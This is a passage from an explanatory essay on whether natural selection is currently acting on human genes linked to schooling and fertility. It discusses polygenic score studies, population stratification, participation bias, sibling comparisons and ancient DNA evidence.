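That test covers only the range from 2.5% to 3.7%, far below 30%. The missing part may also behave differently. Some of it consists of the rare damaging variants described earlier, which are associated with having fewer children and, Abdellaoui and colleagues report, with less schooling. Selection against these variants pushes the genetic component of schooling up, so the full component may be falling more slowly than the extrapolation suggests.

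These changes correspond to small differences in actual schooling. Years of schooling in the Icelandic data have a standard deviation of about 3.5. The fall in the measured score corresponds to about a week less schooling per generation, and the extrapolated fall to 0.08 × √0.30 × 3.5 ≈ 0.15 years, or just under two months. In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), Beauchamp estimated a similar fall of about 1.5 months per generation for Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He notes that actual schooling has risen by far more. At the extrapolated Icelandic rate, one extra year of average schooling would offset more than six generations of selection.

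Kong and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for intelligence tests. They extrapolated a genetic decline of 0.3 IQ points per decade, while measured scores in other countries rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978.

We can use the Icelandic figures to estimate roughly how this selection could affect birth rates. If the variants themselves cause people to have fewer children, and nothing else changes, a fall of 0.029 in the score would raise women's average family size by 0.029 × 0.084, or about 0.002 children per generation. Applying the square-root rule to both numbers raises this to about 0.02 children, which is still less than 1% of the Icelandic average. It is also below the 0.04 children calculated earlier for Danish women from the part of heritability that seems to persist between periods. We would expect this if variants linked to education are only some of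 those that affect fertility.

### Whether the direction has stayed the same

Small changes can add up if selection continues in the same direction long enough. Conley, Laidley and colleagues (2016), in *Assortative mating and differential fertility by phenotype and genotype*, looked for a trend across birth cohorts among 8,855 white participants in the Health and Retirement Study, the survey of older Americans that Beauchamp also used. The gap in family size between people with more and less schooling widened between the cohorts born in 1920 and 1955, but the link between the education score and family size did not change detectably.

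Average family size roughly halved over the same period, from a predicted 3.6 children for people born in 1919 to 1.7 for those born in 1955. A constant difference in number of children would therefore be about twice as large relative to the average, and selection would be about twice as strong. However, Conley and colleagues found a similar pattern using a statistical model for counts, which usually measures proportional differences. The link is also weak enough that a sample of this size could miss a moderate change.

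Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, used the same survey to study participants and their parents and children. They analysed 68 existing polygenic scores for 8,827 white participants. They measured the parents' fertility by the participants' number of siblings, and the children's fertility by the number of grandchildren per child. For each generation, they compared each score's association with schooling to its association with family size. Across the scores, the correlation between these associations was −0.83 for the participants, −0.32 for their parents and −0.43 for their children, so scores that predicted longer schooling tended to predict smaller families in all three generations.

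The results for parents and children are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the parents ran from −0.63 to −0.01, and a participant's own score only partly predicts their children's scores. But Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found much the same in UK Biobank, with similar associations for participants and their parents. For eight of their 33 scores, selection was significantly stronger among younger participants than older ones.

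The evidence covers only three generations, and the direction of selection has probably changed before. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a study of about 15,000 English wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. The link between income and family size generally turned negative with industrialisation. In several rich countries it now seems to be turning positive again, perhaps because women can more easily combine a career with children. If the link is turning positive, selection on education-linked variants could weaken or reverse among people born after about 1975, who are too young to be included in these studies of completed families. Beauchamp warns against projecting his estimate beyond a single generation.

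### Scores for health and body size

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 British people of European ancestry and tested them against fertility in the 348,595 who were old enough to have mostly finished having children. They weighted the volunteers to resemble the wider population, which made the estimated effects 48% larger on average. After weighting, 23 of the 33 scores had a clear association with number of children. Scores for higher earnings, longer schooling and better health generally went with fewer children, while scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), depression and heart disease went with more. The individual effects were small. Among people who left school before 16, an ADHD score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.05 more children, according to *The natural selection paper, part 1*, a plain-language account of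 the study.

In the American sample, only five of the 68 scores passed a strict test for chance results. People had more children if they had higher scores for ADHD or smoking, and fewer if they had higher scores for education, a later first birth or good self-rated health. Hugh-Jones and Edwards then corrected for noise in the scores, using the formula

corrected slope = measured slope × √(h² / R²),

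where R² is the share of variation in the trait that the score explains. This is the square-root rule from Iceland again, with the same assumption that unmeasured variants behave like measured ones. For cognitive performance, the corrected genetic change was −0.055 standard deviations per generation. They translate this into a loss of about 0.6 IQ points, other things being equal, but say that it "can only be considered a guess". The estimates for self-rated health, depressive symptoms and asthma were larger than those for education or cognitive performance. Many had margins of error running from almost nothing to more than 0.1 standard deviations.

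A trait's association with fertility can be a misleading guide to genetic change. In *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2018) used UK Biobank to measure selection gradients on traits and estimate how far the same genetic variants influenced each trait and number of children. Taller men had slightly more children, but the genetic correlation between men's height and number of children was close to zero, so selection on men's height should produce little genetic change.

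Studies that measure only schooling, including the Estonian one in the previous section, can miss selection on the genetic variants linked to it. The selection gradient on schooling was only −0.009 in men, compared with −0.061 in women, which suggests there is little selection on men's schooling. But the genetic correlation between schooling and reproductive success was −0.25 in men, not far from the −0.32 in women. Similarly, in the Icelandic data, men with more schooling had slightly more children than other men with the same polygenic score for education, but men with higher scores had fewer children than other men with the same schooling.

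Sanjak and colleagues also found that variants for later menopause were associated with having fewer children, with a genetic correlation of −0.17. This conflicts with the Framingham prediction that menopause will come later. The genetic correlation between age at first birth and women's reproductive success was −0.59, the strongest in the study and close to the earlier British and Dutch estimate of −0.62.

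In *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) later extended the trait-based part of this method to 74 traits in UK Biobank. They caution that number of children is a crude measure of selection, and that the causation may run the other way because having children can change some traits.

### Why young parents matter so much

In Iceland, people with high polygenic scores for education have lower fertility almost entirely because they have fewer children at young ages. Children born to mothers aged 21 or younger are 18% of the total, and when they are excluded, the association between women's scores and family size disappears. Women with higher scores also have fewer children between 22 and 30, but after 30 they make up for that shortfall, though not for the one before 22.

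The association can reverse when researchers compare women who had their first child at similar ages. Women with high education scores tend to start later and so have fewer children, but among women who start late, those with more schooling tend to have larger families. When Sanjak and colleagues included both schooling and age at first birth in a regression, the coefficient on women's schooling changed from negative to positive.

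Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found such reversals across many traits. They divided mothers into three groups by age at first birth and, within each group, estimated the slope relating each score to number of children. The slopes for the youngest and oldest groups had a correlation of −0.83, so a score associated with more children among young mothers was usually associated with fewer among older ones. The ADHD score, for example, predicted larger families in the youngest third and smaller families in the other two groups. Controlling for age at first birth reversed the sign for 18 of the 33 scores.

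These comparisons help to explain the selection, but they do not show that it is absent. They leave out childless women, and the variants themselves seem to influence age at first birth. The change in the next generation depends on the slope across everyone, which is negative for the education score. If more people start families late, there will be fewer very young parents to produce that slope, and selection on these variants could weaken.

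### An economic explanation

Selection in Britain was also strongest among people with low incomes, little education or no partner living with them. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory of fertility that goes back to Gary Becker. Some genetic variants are associated with greater human capital, meaning skills and other characteristics that raise a person's earnings. Higher earnings make children easier to afford, which economists call the income effect, but they also increase the pay a parent loses by spending time on childcare, which is the substitution effect. A parent who gives up a tenth of their working time to care for a child loses £2,000 a year if they earn £20,000, and £6,000 if they earn £60,000.

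In the simplest version of their model, a person with wage W has N children, each taking up a share b of working time. Income is Y = (1 − bN)W, and the person chooses N to maximise

u(Y) + aN,

where u(Y) is the satisfaction that income brings and a is the strength of the wish for children. A higher wage changes the benefit of another child by

−b u′(Y) − bY u″(Y).

The first term is the substitution effect, which is negative because the lost income has value. The second is the income effect. It is positive because u″ is negative, meaning that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has more. If the value of an extra pound is proportional to Y^(−σ), the two terms add up to −b(1 − σ)Y^(−σ). For σ between 0 and 1, this total is negative and moves towards zero as income rises. Higher earning power should then reduce fertility most among people with low incomes, and the genetic variants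 linked to earning power should be under the strongest selection in that group.

A fuller version of the model, with two periods of life, makes similar predictions about single parents, people with little education and people who start families early. British data fit all of these predictions, but Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui developed the model to explain those data. The American study gave a more independent test. For each of the 68 scores, Hugh-Jones and Edwards checked whether selection was stronger in the group where the theory predicts it. About 34 scores should fit the prediction by chance.

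| Groups compared | Britain: typical ratio of slopes | United States: scores that fit, out of 68 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high income | 7 | 49 (41–57) |
| Without and with a partner or spouse | 4 | 43 (35–51) |
| Less and more education | 3.5 | 33 (20–46) |
| Earlier and later first birth | often reversed | 42 (30–54) |

The results matched the theory's predictions for income and marriage. For education they were no better than chance, and for age at first birth they were inconclusive. The American sample is much smaller, but Hugh-Jones and Edwards think it would have shown differences as large as the British ones. They suggest that the value of extra income may fall less steeply in the United States, or that ethnic differences there capture some of the variation that income and education capture in Britain. The broader finding that scores linked to longer schooling go with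 fewer children does not favour this theory in particular, because any theory in which education reduces fertility predicts it.

Schooling itself accounts for only part of the selection. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui estimated that a person's education explained a median of 25% of the association between each score and fertility. Among Icelandic women, Kong and colleagues found that adjusting for schooling reduced the association by 27%, from 0.097 fewer children to 0.071. Among women with only the compulsory ten years of education, the association was still 0.079. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score also reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards. A better measure of earning power than years of schooling might account for more of the association.

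Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also considered other explanations. A stronger wish for children would not explain why selection is weaker at higher incomes. Welfare benefits varied greatly over the twentieth century, while most of the associations stayed stable. In the United States, selection on education-linked variants also predates the main expansion of welfare in the 1960s. People who said they took risks had more children, but controlling for this reduced the typical slope by only 2%. Risk-taking was measured with a single yes-or-no question, so this is weak evidence against a role for impulsive behaviour.

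### Evidence from other populations

These estimates all concern changes within a population and do not support comparisons between ancestry groups. The weights in a score come mainly from people of European ancestry. Many of the variants are only correlated with nearby variants that affect the trait, and the strength of that correlation differs between ancestry groups, as do people's environments. *The Bell Curve Revisited*, an American study that used such scores, left out claims about racial inequality because the method cannot give unbiased estimates across groups with different continental ancestries. Hugh-Jones and Edwards analysed 2,319 black Americans separately and again found that scores linked to longer schooling tended to go with fewer children. They warn that the smaller sample and the scores' different accuracy make it hard to compare the strength of selection with that among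 white Americans.

A 2023 review, *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, notes a lack of information about such selection in African and Asian populations. Abdellaoui and colleagues describe an association study of schooling in South Korea and Taiwan that found a genetic correlation of 0.87 with the European results, so many of the same variants seem to matter for schooling in both places. Testing whether these variants are also associated with smaller families in East Asia, where fertility is now lowest, requires data on completed family size.

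## How ancestry and volunteering can distort genetic evidence of selection

The links between polygenic scores and family size are so weak that a small bias could create a false link or hide a real one. People whose ancestors came from different places often differ in both their DNA and their way of life, which can create a false link. Studies can also miss a real link because the people who volunteer their DNA are not typical of the public.

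### Population stratification

Population stratification produces false genetic associations when ancestry groups differ in both variant frequencies and environment. Suppose a country has two regions of equal size. In the north, a variant has a frequency of 60% and people average 2.2 children, because housing is cheap. In the south, its frequency is 40% and people average 1.8 children. Within each region, carriers and non-carriers have equally large families, so the variant has no effect.

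A researcher who pools the regions will still find an association. Northerners have 1.2 copies on average and southerners 0.8, so the covariance between copies and children is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The variance in copies is 0.48 within each region plus 0.04 between them, or 0.52. The slope is 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08 children per copy, four times the typical association in the largest study of family size. Adding region to the regression reduces the slope to zero.

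The variant does become more common in this country. Weighted by number of children, its frequency rises from 0.50 to (0.6 × 2.2 + 0.4 × 1.8) / 4 = 0.51. But it spreads only because northerners have larger families, and it would stop spreading if northern housing became as expensive as southern housing. A study can therefore be right that a variant is becoming more common even if stratification explains the increase, but such an increase is not re-adaptation.

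Real populations rarely divide so neatly, so researchers use principal components, the main directions in which people's DNA varies. Within Europe, plotting people on the first two components roughly reproduces a map of the continent. Including the components in a regression means comparing people of similar ancestry. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui corrected their scores for British people for 100 components.

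Such corrections can leave some stratification behind, and they can also remove real differences. In *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a standard adjustment to a polygenic score for skin colour. It removed all the group differences, even though skin colour does differ genetically between populations from different continents.

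### The height case

For several years, height seemed to provide the best evidence of selection on a trait that depends on many genetic variants. Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. *Evidence of widespread selection on standing variation in Europe at height-associated SNPs* (Turchin et al., 2012) reported that variants associated with greater height were also more common in the north, and that chance was unlikely to explain the difference. *Detection of human adaptation during the past 2000 years* (Field et al., 2016) concluded that such variants had recently become more common among the ancestors of the British. The signal grew stronger when researchers included thousands of variants with weaker associations, as expected if selection had acted on very many genes at once.

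The weights for these variants came mainly from GIANT, a consortium that combined dozens of studies of height. Each study corrected for ancestry separately, and some stratification remained. For example, if northerners are taller partly because of diet, any variant that is more common in the north will seem to increase height slightly.

An error too small to notice in one variant can become large when a score adds up many variants. Suppose a score uses 10,000 variants whose frequencies differ by 2 percentage points between north and south, and stratification adds 0.005 cm to the weight of whichever version is more common in the north. Each variant then adds 2 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0002 cm to the predicted difference between the regions, for a total of 2 cm. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving a difference of about 0.02 cm.

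Two groups repeated the analyses with weights from UK Biobank, whose participants are mostly of British ancestry and were measured in the same way. In *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) found that the signals of selection became much weaker or disappeared. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification in genome-wide association studies*, and found that signals from large numbers of weakly associated variants were extremely sensitive to stratification. An earlier sibling analysis had seemed to confirm selection on height, but a computing error had left stratification in its published estimates.

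The height studies inferred past selection from differences between places. Studies of selection today mostly compare people within one country, so a false difference between northern and southern Europe affects them less. However, their genetic scores use the same kind of weights. If a score for education partly reflects where people's ancestors lived, and family size also varies by region, some of the association between the score and family size will be due to region.

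### Participation bias

UK Biobank invited about nine million people aged 40 to 69, and only about 5.5% took part. Participants were healthier and better educated than the public. Volunteering can distort the association between a genetic score and family size if it depends on both.

Imagine 1,000 people with a high education score and 1,000 with a low one, each of whom has either one child or three. Of the high scorers, 600 have one child and 400 have three, an average of 1.8 children. Of the low scorers, 400 have one and 600 have three, an average of 2.2. Everyone has a 4% chance of volunteering except low scorers with three children, who are busier and have a 2% chance.

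| | One child | Three children | Average among volunteers | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers who volunteer | 24 | 16 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Low scorers who volunteer | 16 | 12 | 1.86 | 2.20 |

A true difference of 0.4 children shrinks to 0.06. If volunteering had depended on the score alone, both averages would have been correct. Researchers can correct this bias if they know each person's chance of taking part, by weighting each volunteer by one divided by that chance. The 12 low scorers with three children then count twice as much as the other volunteers, and the low scorers' average returns to 2.2.

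Researchers usually have no DNA from people who declined to take part in a study. Taylor, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the association of genetic factors with participation*, avoided this problem by studying people who had already joined a British birth cohort and given DNA, some of whom later stopped taking part. Among 7,486 mothers, those with higher genetic scores for education took part more, and those with higher scores for ADHD, depression or smoking took part less. These scores are also associated with family size.

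The loss of some mothers from the study also changed a genetic association. In the full sample, each standard deviation increase in the education score was associated with 15% lower odds of ever having smoked. Among the 43% who attended the most recent clinic, the odds were only 4% lower, and the data were compatible with no difference. Common genetic variants accounted for 20–27% of the variation in mothers' participation. Taylor and colleagues measured whether people stayed in a study, and different factors could influence whether they join one.

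In *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes*, Benonisdottir and Kong (2023) looked for genetic influences on volunteering in pairs of close relatives who had both joined UK Biobank. Two siblings inherit the same copy of some stretches of a parent's genome and different copies of others. If a variant makes people more likely to volunteer, a shared copy raises both siblings' chances of joining, so the variant should be more common on the stretches that participating siblings share than on those they don't. They found this pattern across the genome. They also estimated a correlation of about 0.37 between the genetic influences on participation and on education, so volunteering also has genetic influences that have little to do with schooling.

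In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) measured how volunteering affects the results of genetic research. They estimated each volunteer's chance of taking part from 14 characteristics that a representative survey had also recorded, then used those estimates to weight the volunteers in repeated association studies of 19 traits. Weighting changed heritability estimates by at most 5 percentage points, but it changed some genetic correlations by as much as 0.31. Correlations between two traits are more exposed to this bias because both traits can affect who volunteers. Estimates of selection rely on such a correlation, between a trait or genetic score and number of children.

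Weighting made Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's estimates of selection effects in Britain 48% larger on average. The weights, which came from van Alten and colleagues, match volunteers to the eligible population on sex, birth year, location, education, employment, health, age at death, household size, home ownership and number of cars.

This correction is probably incomplete because the weights do not match people directly on number of children, and household size is a poor substitute once children have left home. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui expect any remaining bias to make selection look weaker than it is. That is plausible, but the weights cannot test it because they are based only on characteristics recorded in the population data. Weighting also makes estimates less precise. In Schoeler and colleagues' analysis, about 270,000 weighted volunteers gave only as much information as roughly 100,000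 unweighted ones.

### Comparing siblings

A parent has two copies of each part of the genome and passes on one of them at random. Full siblings therefore have the same ancestry, but which variants each of them gets is a matter of chance. Researchers can use this to fit

difference in number of children = b × difference in copies + error.

In the example of the two regions, siblings come from the same region, so the one with more copies has no more children than the other and b is zero. Siblings also grow up in the same home, so comparing them removes the effects of their parents' genes on that home. For example, if parents with certain variants read more to their children, children who inherit those variants will do better at school partly because of the reading, but their brothers and sisters who did not inherit them are read to as well.

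Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) combined data on 178,086 siblings in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*. Genetic associations with schooling and age at first birth were roughly half as strong between siblings as in the wider population, while those with height were about a tenth weaker. The reduction for number of children seemed even larger than for schooling, but the estimate was very imprecise. Associations with traits such as cholesterol hardly changed. In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied 34 traits within families and found that, for most of them, confounding contributed substantially to the associations seen in the wider population.

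These results matter for the forecasts in earlier sections. If the true effects of all variants were half as large as the estimates, the variants would explain a quarter as much variation. The 10% of variation in number of children that common variants explained among British and Dutch women would fall to 2.5%. The Danish twin studies suggest a smaller reduction, because they attributed only 2–5% of the variation to the environment that twins share, which includes their region and their parents' influence. The sibling data are not precise enough to show how large the reduction is.

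Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui do not expect such inflation to change a score's association with number of children, or the resulting change in gene frequencies. This is reasonable for gene frequencies, but the effect on behaviour will be smaller than predicted. If only half of the Icelandic education score's link with schooling comes from the variants a person inherits, the predicted loss of about a week's schooling per generation falls to about half a week.

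The main disadvantage of sibling studies is low precision. For a single variant, the standard error from n siblings in pairs is 2√(1 − r) times as large as that from n unrelated people, where r is the correlation between siblings' numbers of children. If r is 0.15, about the level in the Danish fraternal twins, the standard error is 1.84 times as large, so a sibling study needs about 3.4 times as many people for the same precision. Even if all the siblings in Howe and colleagues' study had finished having children, the estimated effect of a variant with a frequency of 50% and a true effect of 0.02 children per copy would typically be only 2.7 standard errors from zero, while genome-wide studies require about 5.5.

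Sibling comparisons do not remove participation bias, and could make it worse because two members of the same family have to volunteer. They also exclude people without siblings.

### Following frequencies through time with ancient DNA

Ancient DNA lets researchers observe changes in gene frequencies directly instead of predicting them from family sizes. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Large migrations took place in this period, and newcomers often had different gene frequencies from the people already there, so a variant could become more common without selection.

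To separate the two, the researchers fitted this equation for each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + st + g.

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population a person belonged to, α is a constant, t is the date in units of two generations (58 years), and g is the part that genetic relatedness between people can explain. The selection coefficient, s, measures any steady trend that remains. If migrants brought a variant with them, their descendants should be related to one another and g should account for its spread. If selection favoured the variant, its frequency should have risen over time by more than relatedness predicts.

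The study found 479 regions of the genome with a probability of selection above 99%, compared with 21 in the earlier study that found the most. The median strength of selection was 0.86%, enough to raise a variant's frequency from 10% to about 33% in 10,000 years. The strongest results involved immunity, pigmentation and metabolism. But selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2% of all the change in gene frequencies. Most of the rest came from migration, chance and selection that changed direction.

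Akbari and colleagues also found that over 10,000 years, the polygenic score for body fat fell by about 1.0 standard deviation and the score for schizophrenia by 0.7, while the score for years of schooling rose by 0.6. Most of the rise in the schooling score happened more than 2,000 years ago. Nobody went to school for most of that time, so selection must have acted on some other trait. It is hard to tell which one, because variants linked to longer schooling overlap with those linked to lower diabetes risk.

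In Iceland, the education score recently fell roughly 16 times as fast as the average ancient rise. The ancient and Icelandic scores use different weights, so this ratio is approximate. The opposite directions suggest that selection on these variants can reverse, and that a change over a few generations is a poor guide to the next hundred.

Height was one test of whether the method could handle stratification. Without a correction for relatedness, the height score changed over time more than chance could plausibly explain. With the correction, the trend was no longer significant. However, Howe and colleagues found some evidence among siblings that past selection had favoured taller people, so the question remains open, though the strong claims of the early studies have not been re-established.

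The researchers also repeated the schooling analysis with weights from East Asian studies, in which any stratification should be unrelated to European history, and the result remained strong. Weights from family-based studies gave a result in the same direction. Chance alone would produce such a result 1.5–2.9% of the time, which is modest support given how many traits they examined. Participation bias is less of a concern for the ancient frequencies, since nobody in the ancient sample volunteered, but it could still affect the scores' weights, which come from living volunteers. Burial customs and preservation could also make the ancient sample unrepresentative.

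Other researchers have questioned how much selection the study found. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts generally agreed selection had influenced at least some of the variants, but the Harvard geneticist Sasha Gusev had doubts about the statistical methods and said the findings "still require a leap of faith". The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, welcomed the findings as confirming his earlier model, in which human evolution accelerated.

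The number of regions depends on how the researchers calibrated their test. Their raw results were too extreme, with a median 4.75 times what chance would produce. The usual remedy is to divide every test score by the square root of this figure, 2.18. They argued that this would remove real signals, because selection had affected so much of the genome. Instead, they looked at how often variants were also associated with a trait in UK Biobank. That proportion rose with the evidence for selection and then levelled off, and they took the start of the plateau as the point where nearly all the signals were real. They therefore divided by only 1.51, so a variant needed a raw score of 8.2 to count, rather than the 11.9 required under the usual remedy. Simulations without this kind of selection did not produce the same pattern, which supports their choice, but simulations can leave out features of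 real history.

In a separate analysis, *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) found 24 regions in Europe, far fewer than the larger study. They attribute the difference between scans mainly to where researchers set the threshold for significance. Their method had only about a 50% chance of detecting selection with a strength of 2%, so it would have missed most of the weaker cases in the larger study. They think many such cases probably exist, but consider it unclear how accurately anyone can identify them. They did not test education or other behavioural traits, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding about schooling.

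### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim about selection today is that genetic variants linked to longer schooling are becoming less common. In Iceland, the average genetic score for schooling fell among people born from 1940 onwards by close to the amount their family sizes predicted. The weights used to calculate the score came from studies in other countries, so stratification within Iceland cannot have shaped them. American and British data show selection in the same direction, and correcting for participation bias in Britain made the association between the score and family size stronger. However, these checks do not show that the variants themselves reduce family size, and sibling studies suggest that the variants affect schooling less than the scores imply.

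Selection for earlier first births also looks real, but its genetic effect is uncertain. The Estonian study used a population register, so volunteering could not distort its results, and it still found that people who had their first child earlier had more children. Studies of twins and of unrelated people both provide evidence that genes contribute to this link. But the associations between individual variants and age at first birth are only about half as strong in comparisons between siblings, so predictions that this age will fall by one or two months per generation could be too high.

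The evidence for *FADS1* is unusually good for a single genetic region. Colbran and colleagues estimate that selection in Europe has favoured one version for thousands of years, at a steady strength of about 1%. This is close to the advantage seen today, when each copy is associated with 0.74% more children, and the two estimates come from entirely different data. They also found that selection on the variant for digesting milk had largely faded, which fits the lack of any link between that variant and family size today.

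Other claims are much weaker. Average scores in UK Biobank shifted by around 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, but emigration or changes in who volunteered could have caused this. The larger, extrapolated estimates for Iceland and the United States become even less certain if the scores also capture family background. Early claims of strong selection on height do not hold up. Kleman and colleagues give another reason to be cautious when comparing ancestry groups. Two populations can differ in the frequencies of many relevant variants and still have the same genetic average if the differences cancel out.

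## Which traits selection favours, and whether the wish for children is one of them

Selection could raise birth rates in several ways. It could strengthen the wish for children, or it could favour people who start having sex early, are careless with contraception, are drawn to religions that encourage large families, or have traits associated with leaving school early. Only a stronger wish for children would clearly adapt people to contraception, because people who want children will have them however good birth control becomes. A tendency towards unplanned births loses its advantage once contraception needs no daily effort.

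The correlation between age at first sex and age at first birth has weakened. In a 2021 study, Mills, Tropf and colleagues found that it was 0.60 among UK Biobank participants born before 1941 and 0.31 among those born after 1960.

### What makes family size heritable

In *What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility*, Briley, Tropf and Mills (2016) looked for the inherited traits behind differences in family size. They studied 2,606 pairs of twins, who were American men and women and British women. Like the earlier twin studies of the wish for children, theirs compared one twin's traits with the other twin's number of children to find genetic influences common to both. They entered traits into their model roughly in the order they develop: personality, then cognitive ability and education, then age at first marriage and first birth. The table shows how much of the variation in number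 of children each genetic pathway explained.

| Genetic pathway | American sample | British women |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, ability and education, directly | 5% | 11% |
| Personality, ability and education, through timing | 8% | 10% |
| Timing of marriage and first birth alone | 17% | 17% |
| Unexplained genetic influence | 0% | 0% |

Agreeable people, who describe themselves as warm and helpful, tended to have more children for genetic reasons, and conscientious people, who are organised and hard-working, tended to have fewer. Each trait explained about 2% of the variation in the American sample and 4% in the British one.

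The twin study found no clear genetic link between education and number of children, but it could easily have missed a link as weak as the one in Iceland. The American estimate was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.26, and the British one was even less precise. This imprecision may explain the apparent conflict with the evidence from polygenic scores.

The finding that no genetic influence remained unexplained is also weaker than it looks. Childless people have no age at first birth, so Briley and colleagues used their current age instead, up to a limit of 50 in the American sample and 45 in the British one. Age at first birth therefore partly recorded whether someone had children at all, so it would inevitably predict how many they had. The study also didn't measure the wish for children. A woman who had no children because she never wanted any was treated as having had a very late first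 birth, so an inherited wish would have appeared as a difference in timing.

Much of the genetic influence on age at first marriage was unrelated to the personality traits, cognitive ability or education that the researchers measured. A desire for family life could explain some of the rest. In a review of the field, Kim and Lee (2019) also concluded that much of the genetic influence on fertility is shared with psychological traits, but those traits could include impulsiveness as well as a love of babies.

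### Early births and self-control

Psychologists call impulsive, aggressive or rule-breaking behaviour "externalising". Mills and colleagues estimated a shared genetic tendency towards it from ADHD, the age at which people started smoking and the age at which women first took oral contraceptives. They used this tendency, along with the genetics of age at first period and at menopause, to predict genetic differences in women's age at first birth.

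Together the three predictors accounted for 88% of those differences. The coefficients were 0.90 for externalising, 0.20 for menopause and 0.16 for first period. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.04 and 0.03, so nearly all of the prediction came from behaviour. Mills and colleagues caution that the figure may be too high because only women who have given birth have an age at first birth. Caution is also needed because the measure of externalising already contains some information about reproductive timing, since the age at which a woman first takes the pill depends on when she starts having sex.

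Two long-running studies that followed people from childhood avoid this second problem. *A polygenic score for age‐at‐first‐birth predicts disinhibition* examined 1,999 participants in one and 918 in the other. In both, the genetic score for age at first birth predicted low self-control in childhood and, later, criminal offending and substance dependence. The associations were modest, and earlier puberty did not explain them. Low self-control in childhood accounted for part of the link between the score and later reproductive behaviour.

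Selection may therefore favour impulsiveness, although controlling for attitude to risk hardly changed the estimates of selection in Britain (see the section on polygenic scores). One reason may be that UK Biobank asked people about risk in middle age, whereas they make many of the relevant decisions as teenagers. Mills and colleagues found that age at first birth had a genetic correlation of only about −0.25 with risk tolerance in adulthood, but 0.74 with the age at which people started smoking. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also found that selection was typically almost three times as strong among people who had had more than three sexual partners as among those who had had fewer, which suggests that sexual behaviour matters.

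Education is the other likely reason. Among women, the genetic correlation between years of education and age at first birth was 0.74, and it remained after accounting for risk tolerance, drug use or psychiatric disorders. Mills and colleagues also used genetic variants to investigate cause and effect, and found that education seemed to explain the link between age at first birth and risk-taking. Education and the timing of first births probably affect each other, since a long education can delay a first birth and having a baby can end a woman's schooling.

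Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, studied 5,693 people in Wisconsin born between 1937 and 1940. They used a genetic score for delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. People with higher scores had their first child earlier, but the score explained only 1–2% of the variation in age at first birth. Its link with number of children was weak enough in both sexes to be due to chance.

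The impatience score also shared about 79% of its variation with the genetic score for education. Fieder and Huber warn that overlapping source data can inflate such figures. Even so, it is hard to tell from two scores this similar whether impatience or education matters more. The sample came from a survey of high-school graduates, so it may under-represent people who left school early and became parents very young.

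### Evidence on the wish itself

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui doubt that the wish for children explains the selection they found, because that selection weakens as income rises, whereas in their model a stronger wish for children has more effect at higher incomes. This is a good argument about the scores they tested, which mostly concern education, health, body size and similar traits, but it does not show that selection leaves the wish for children unchanged. A genetic variant that made people want children without affecting their health or earnings would have little effect on any of those scores.

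The Danish twin data allow a rough estimate. The 10% genetic overlap between number of children and the age at which people first tried for a child implies a genetic correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32. The response to selection is this correlation multiplied by the square roots of the two heritabilities and by the standard deviation of relative lifetime reproductive success. Using the figures for women, and assuming the same pattern in men, it is

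0.32 × √0.52 × √0.35 × 0.60 ≈ 0.08

standard deviations per generation, towards trying earlier. This is about as fast as the extrapolated decline in the genetic component of education in Iceland. It is probably an overestimate, because twin studies can exaggerate the heritability that matters for selection, and the age at which people try for a baby also depends on when they meet a partner. Still, it suggests that selection could be acting on motivation even though most of the genetic variation in family size has other sources.

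Nobody appears to have tested this with DNA. A direct test would need a genome-wide study of how many children young adults say they want, and would then compare the results with how many they eventually have. The result might depend on the age at which researchers asked, since the number of children American women expected to have was barely heritable at 21.

### Personality, religion and conservative attitudes

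Researchers have more data on personality, usually measured as five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). The results vary between times and places. In *Religion, personality and fertility*, Collins describes a study by the psychologist Markus Jokela. It found that openness became more strongly linked to low fertility over time in both sexes, as did conscientiousness in women. The finding on conscientiousness agrees with the twin data.

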